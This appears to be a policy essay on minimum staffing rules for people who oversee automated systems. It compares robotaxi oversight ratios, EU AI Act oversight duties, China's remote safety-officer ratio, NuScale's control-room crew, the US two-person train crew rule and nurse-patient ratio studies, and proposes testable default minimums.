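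A fixed staffing ratio is the easiest minimum to check, but it affects small and large fleets differently. Suppose a rule requires one overseer for every 50 vehicles, and each vehicle needs a minute of help an hour. A company with 300 vehicles must have six overseers on duty, and requests wait 35 seconds on average. A company with 3,000 vehicles must have 60, and the average wait is under a second, because a large pool copes better when requests bunch together. Even with 52 overseers, the large company would answer faster than the small one.

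A general duty to have enough staff lets staffing vary with the size of the fleet. But regulators struggle to enforce it before something goes wrong, because without a set number a firm can keep claiming that its staff are sufficient. The FCA's review of trading firms, for example, did not specify how many alerts per person would be too many.

Disclosing staffing figures works only if the people who read them can act on them. A passenger could choose the robotaxi company with more remote assistants, but a cyclist can't choose which company's cars are on the road.

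### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act relies mainly on a general duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Overseers need competence and training to recognize a bad output, and authority to change it. "Support" is vaguer and could include time, tools and colleagues. If an employer gives one well-trained person with full authority 10,000 automated rejections to check each day, six productive hours allow about two seconds for each. A regulator could argue that this person lacks the necessary support, but Article 26 sets no workload limit to settle the matter.

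Article 26(3) of the EU AI Act leaves deployers free to organize their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates. The Act therefore sets no general ratio of overseers to systems. A provider could recommend one in its instructions, which Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow, but it isn't clear whether a regulator could enforce that ratio against a deployer who relied on Article 26(3). A provider that wants to sell its system also has little reason to ask for many overseers.

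Inspectors could start with the system's logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months. If the logs record when a reviewer opened and closed each case, inspectors could easily find reviews that lasted only two seconds. A large company that breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14(5) does set a minimum number of people for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks an office door. EU or national law can also waive it for policing, migration, border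 control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and police and border agencies are among the most likely users of remote biometric identification.

The two people who check a match will probably see the same blurred image, so they may make the same mistake. An inspector can tell from the log that two people approved every match, but not whether the second one looked properly. Approvals two seconds apart would suggest that the second person did not.

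The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, weakened Article 4, a separate duty to improve employees' AI literacy that isn't limited to high-risk systems. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among relevant staff. Now they must take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a specific level. EU lawmakers justified the change partly by the burden on smaller companies.

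Even the original literacy duty required little. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* advised companies to keep training records but said they needed no formal certification, and Interface notes that the Commission's guidance prescribed no curriculum or assessment. A company could therefore show all its staff the same half-hour video and keep the attendance list as its record. Article 26(2) is stricter because it requires people who oversee high-risk systems to actually have the necessary competence.

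The high-risk duties have not taken effect. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the postponed dates as December 2, 2027 for uses such as biometrics, employment and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for safety components in products that EU law already regulates. A system in service before its date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. An employer that installs screening software in November 2027 might avoid Article 26 for years.

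On May 19, 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, a system may be exempt if it only points a person to relevant data, but not if it recommends a decision. A company therefore can't avoid the rules just by letting a person make the final choice.

Most of the oversight jobs described so far fall outside Article 26. For motor vehicles, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves oversight requirements to each industry's own legislation. Content moderation and algorithmic trading are not on its list of high-risk uses. Of the overseers discussed at length, radiologists who check AI reports on scans are the most likely to benefit from Article 26, but not before August 2028.

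### China's ratio for driverless taxis

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a driver or safety officer on board every automated bus and, in principle, every automated truck. Taxis also need one unless they are fully autonomous. A city government may let fully autonomous taxis operate in designated areas with remote safety officers, with at least one officer for every three vehicles.

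The guidelines also require safety officers to know the routes and be able to take control in an emergency, and companies to retrain them promptly when the driving software changes. Local authorities may set stricter requirements.

Companies have since reported much looser ratios, such as Pony.ai's 20 vehicles per operator in early 2025. It isn't clear how these ratios fit the guidelines, which do not mention looser local limits. The guidelines cover vehicles the industry ministry has approved for the market, so they may not apply to cars running on test permits. Pony.ai may also count its remote assistants differently from the ministry's safety officers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the guidelines, had found no final version online by October 2025.

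China's industry ministry has since proposed mandatory national safety requirements for automated driving systems, and the comment period closed on April 13, 2026. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) describes existing regulation as fragmented, so a company's staffing may still depend on the city it operates in.

For a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, a limit of three per person requires 1,000 people on duty, compared with 150 at a limit of 20. If each vehicle needs a minute of help an hour, someone with three vehicles is busy 5 percent of the time. The job would be very dull, and most of those people would not make the answers any faster. But if safety officers have to watch the road and take over in time to prevent a crash, even three vehicles may be too many. A ratio makes sense only if the rule also specifies whether the person watches the road or waits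 for requests.

Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, argues in ETSC's *China mandates human supervisors in automated vehicles* that driverless cars should have a professional backup driver until companies prove the cars safer than human drivers. This requirement would delay the driverless operation that could provide some of that proof.

### A nuclear control room with three operators

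American nuclear plants have had a fixed staffing minimum since 1983, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule in response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The rule's staffing table covers control rooms that run one or two reactors, and the rule also requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fueled reactor. NuScale, a reactor company, wanted to run 12 small reactors from one control room, for which the rule would have required 12 operators at the controls.

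In 2015 NuScale proposed a crew of six, which the NRC lists as a shift manager, a control room supervisor, a technical advisor and three reactor operators. In August 2016, two crews each went through three demanding scenarios in a simulator, and the NRC audited one of the two weeks of testing, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The regulator accepted the six-person crew. In 2020 NuScale asked to cut the crew to three and drop the technical advisor, a post the NRC had created after Three Mile Island.

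NuScale (2021) published the NRC's evaluation of the smaller crew. The company had tested the crew with three new scenarios and had also made some of the automation fail. In one scenario, the crew could not prevent damage to a reactor core. In another, it had to handle a serious event at one reactor and problems at a second. The last scenario affected every reactor, and the crew had to perform many manual shutdown steps.

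The crews completed every time-limited task on time. They left one administrative task unfinished to deal with an emergency. Average workload for each job ranged from 10 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100, though one supervisor's score reached 80. Crew members averaged 97 percent on checks of how well they understood the plant's condition.

This test alone is weak evidence. If two crews ran three scenarios each, there were six successful runs, but crews that fail a third of the time would still pass all six about 9 percent of the time. NuScale ran the test itself, although the NRC examined the method and watched recordings. All three operators were in the control room when each scenario began, but the staffing plan allows one to be elsewhere on the site. The scenarios tested how crews handle emergencies and didn't test whether they stay alert through months of quiet shifts.

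The reactor's design was a better argument for the smaller crew. Operators don't have to act in the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. In rarer and worse accidents, only two human actions are important, and one person can do both from the control room. The NRC made these features conditions of its approval in May 2021. If a later version of the plant requires operators to do more, its owner can't rely on the approval without further evaluation. Each plant must also request an exemption from the fixed minimum.

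A robotaxi company could similarly argue for fewer remote assistants if its cars always reached a safe place when nobody answered. A regulator would have good reason to ask for proof that they do, since Waymo cars stopped in intersections during the San Francisco blackout.

### Two people on a train

American trains carried about five crew members in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). No federal regulation set a minimum. Regulators took more interest after July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Canada's Transportation Safety Board could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. After an oil train crashed in Casselton, North Dakota, a few months later, its larger crew helped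 keep the fire under control.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the FRA adopted a two-person rule in 2024. More than 98.5 percent of about 13,500 public comments supported the new proposal, but that support is not evidence of how many accidents the rule prevents.

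The rule allows many exceptions. Small and mid-sized railroads may run one-person freight trains that carry no hazardous materials if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures. One such measure is an alerter, which sounds an alarm if the engineer stops responding and brakes the train if there is still no response. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval for one-person crews, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person. They must submit a risk assessment, and the FRA must find the plan "as safe or safer than" a two-person crew. Railroads that win approval send the FRA safety data every year.

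Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected all their arguments by two votes to one, as FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reports, and the rule remains in force. The judges considered whether the FRA had acted reasonably and within its powers, and did not have to decide whether two people are safer than one.

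The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person train crews have operated safely and that no substantial data show a need for a second person. But disasters like Lac-Mégantic are so rare that ordinary accident records couldn't show that a second person is unnecessary either.

The railroads also objected to the labor costs. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the court gave their cost predictions less weight partly because the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) might approve one-person crews. That reasoning depends on how quickly approvals come. First Coast Railroad petitioned in May 2025 to run one-person trains on two lines. The FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving a petition, but its notice inviting public comments on this one, *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person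 Train Crew Operations* (2026), appeared 11 months after the railroad petitioned. The railroad may have had to supply missing information first.

### Nurses and patients

Nursing provides better evidence on outcomes, because hospitals treat many patients and record how many die. California has limited the number of patients per nurse since 2004. The limit on ordinary medical and surgical wards was six at first and has been five since 2005. It applies at all times, so hospitals must cover nurses' breaks.

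Aiken and colleagues (2010) compared California, which limited the number of patients per nurse, with New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which did not. They estimated that matching California's ratios would have reduced deaths among surgical patients by 13.9 percent in New Jersey and 10.6 percent in Pennsylvania. Because the study compared states at one time, other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the gap in deaths. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2012) followed California hospitals over time. Hospitals that had been below the standard hired more nurses per patient, but their measured patient safety did not improve relative to other hospitals.

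Queensland, Australia, introduced minimum nurse staffing levels in selected public hospitals in July 2016. Wards had to average no more than four patients per nurse during the day and evening, and seven at night. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others before the change and two years after it.

| Change after two years | Hospitals with minimums | Other hospitals |
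|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | Down 11% | Up 7%, possibly by chance |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change | Up 6% |

Patients' stays also shortened in both groups, but more in the hospitals with minimums. McHugh and colleagues estimated that the shorter stays and avoided readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. The government chose which hospitals the minimums covered, so the study was not a randomized trial. But it tracked changes over time against a control group, which is much stronger evidence than anyone has for a supervision ratio for driverless cars.

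The result is most relevant to overseers with a steady flow of work. A nurse with four patients instead of six can spend more time with each, and a moderator with fewer posts can read each one properly. Someone who watches a reliable machine already has plenty of time, and adding a second person may lead both to check less. Moving toward four or five patients per nurse helped in Queensland and perhaps in California, but the studies don't show that this is the best number.

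### Arguments for a minimum

A minimum protects careful companies from being undercut. At the full cost of $51 an hour for each post, a robotaxi company with 20 cars per assistant pays about $1.36 more per car-hour than a rival with 43. A legal cap of 20 cars per assistant would remove the rival's advantage. But the cap could become a target. A company that would have chosen 15 cars per assistant may find it hard to justify the expense once regulators have implied that 20 is safe.

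Customers can't provide the same protection because they can't see how well a company oversees its machines. Publishing request rates and waiting times would be less intrusive than minimum staffing and would leave companies free to improve their software and cut staff. But companies keep their request rates secret, so regulators would have to make disclosure compulsory. Even then, disclosure would do little for people who never chose to deal with the company.

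Minimum staffing rules are also easy to enforce. An inspector can check for a two-person train crew by looking into the cab, while judging whether a bank's compliance staff understand its algorithms takes interviews and expertise. Easy enforcement matters most where a regulator has few technical employees. Remote work makes counting harder, because the overseers may be in another country and the number of active machines changes by the minute. Companies could send regulators automatic records of the overseers on duty and the machines running, which inspectors could compare with login data.

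### Arguments against a minimum

Fixed staffing numbers can go out of date quickly. The 1983 nuclear rule had no staffing table for a control room with 12 reactors, and a limit of three taxis per person could soon be outdated too if cars need less help each year. A rule can include an expiry date or a way to apply for an exemption, as the nuclear and rail rules show. The regulator approved NuScale's three-person plan in less than a year, which is fast for a nuclear regulator but would be slow for a company that updates its software every few weeks.

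A company can also meet a minimum with token staff. Uber's safety driver in Tempe was in her seat but watching television, and a company could meet a two-person rule even if both people were on their phones. This is a good reason to add training requirements, attention checks and planted test cases to a minimum. The minimum is still useful, because someone has to be present to catch a failure, and no amount of training lets one moderator read 10,000 posts a day carefully.

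The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows what the minimum should be. NASA's working group gave up looking for a universal ratio of operators to drones. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) withdrew one crew-size rule for lack of data and adopted another five years later. A minimum based on such weak evidence could waste hundreds of salaries or give false reassurance.

Companies don't know the right staffing number either, so leaving the decision to them doesn't remove the uncertainty, and they have a financial reason to guess low. When the evidence is poor, there is a case for making companies produce more of it. They hold the records of requests, waits and mistakes, so they can do it at much lower cost than a regulator or an injured pedestrian.

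### A default that companies can test their way out of

One option is to set a default minimum and allow exceptions. Under the two-person train rule, a large railroad that wants a smaller crew has to show that its plan is at least as safe. California similarly requires a safety driver in self-driving test cars until the company obtains a separate permit to test without one. The default doesn't have to be precise, since a company with good evidence doesn't have to follow it.

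Suppose a city sets a default of one overseer for every 10 driverless taxis. The fleet of 300 in the earlier storm example would need 30 on duty. The company could show that eight are enough on an ordinary day, but eight would not be enough in a simulated storm, if the regulator also asked for one. The company could then propose either 19 people on duty, or eight on duty and 11 more who can start within a few minutes, and run the test again.

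The test also has to measure whether overseers give the right answers. If they catch all of 59 planted errors, the company can be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than 5 percent of errors like those. If they miss one, they must catch the other 92 of 93 for the same confidence. At a minute each, 93 trials take about an hour and a half, so a robotaxi company could run far more trials than NuScale did. The regulator should choose the errors and pick the overseers at random from the roster. Otherwise, the company could pick its best people and rehearse the answers with them.

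Approval should lapse when the conditions behind it change. The NRC's approval of the three-person crew holds only while the reactor needs very little from its operators. For taxis, the conditions could include a maximum rate of requests per mile and a list of approved cities. A major software update would require at least a short repeat of the test. A company that broke a condition would go back to the default until it passed the test again.

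How strict the default should be depends on how fast the regulator can judge the tests. If approvals take years, a strict default becomes a fixed minimum, and companies with excellent software have to pay for staff they don't need. If the regulator approves every application, the default protects nobody. Under a lenient default, companies that can already run with few people have no reason to take the test.

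In the example, cutting 30 posts to 19 would save the company about $5 million a year, which would pay for a lot of testing. A start-up with 20 taxis would need only two people on duty under the default, and would probably accept it. But two people may not be enough for 20 taxis in a flood, so even companies that accept the default should have to show how they would get their cars off the road.
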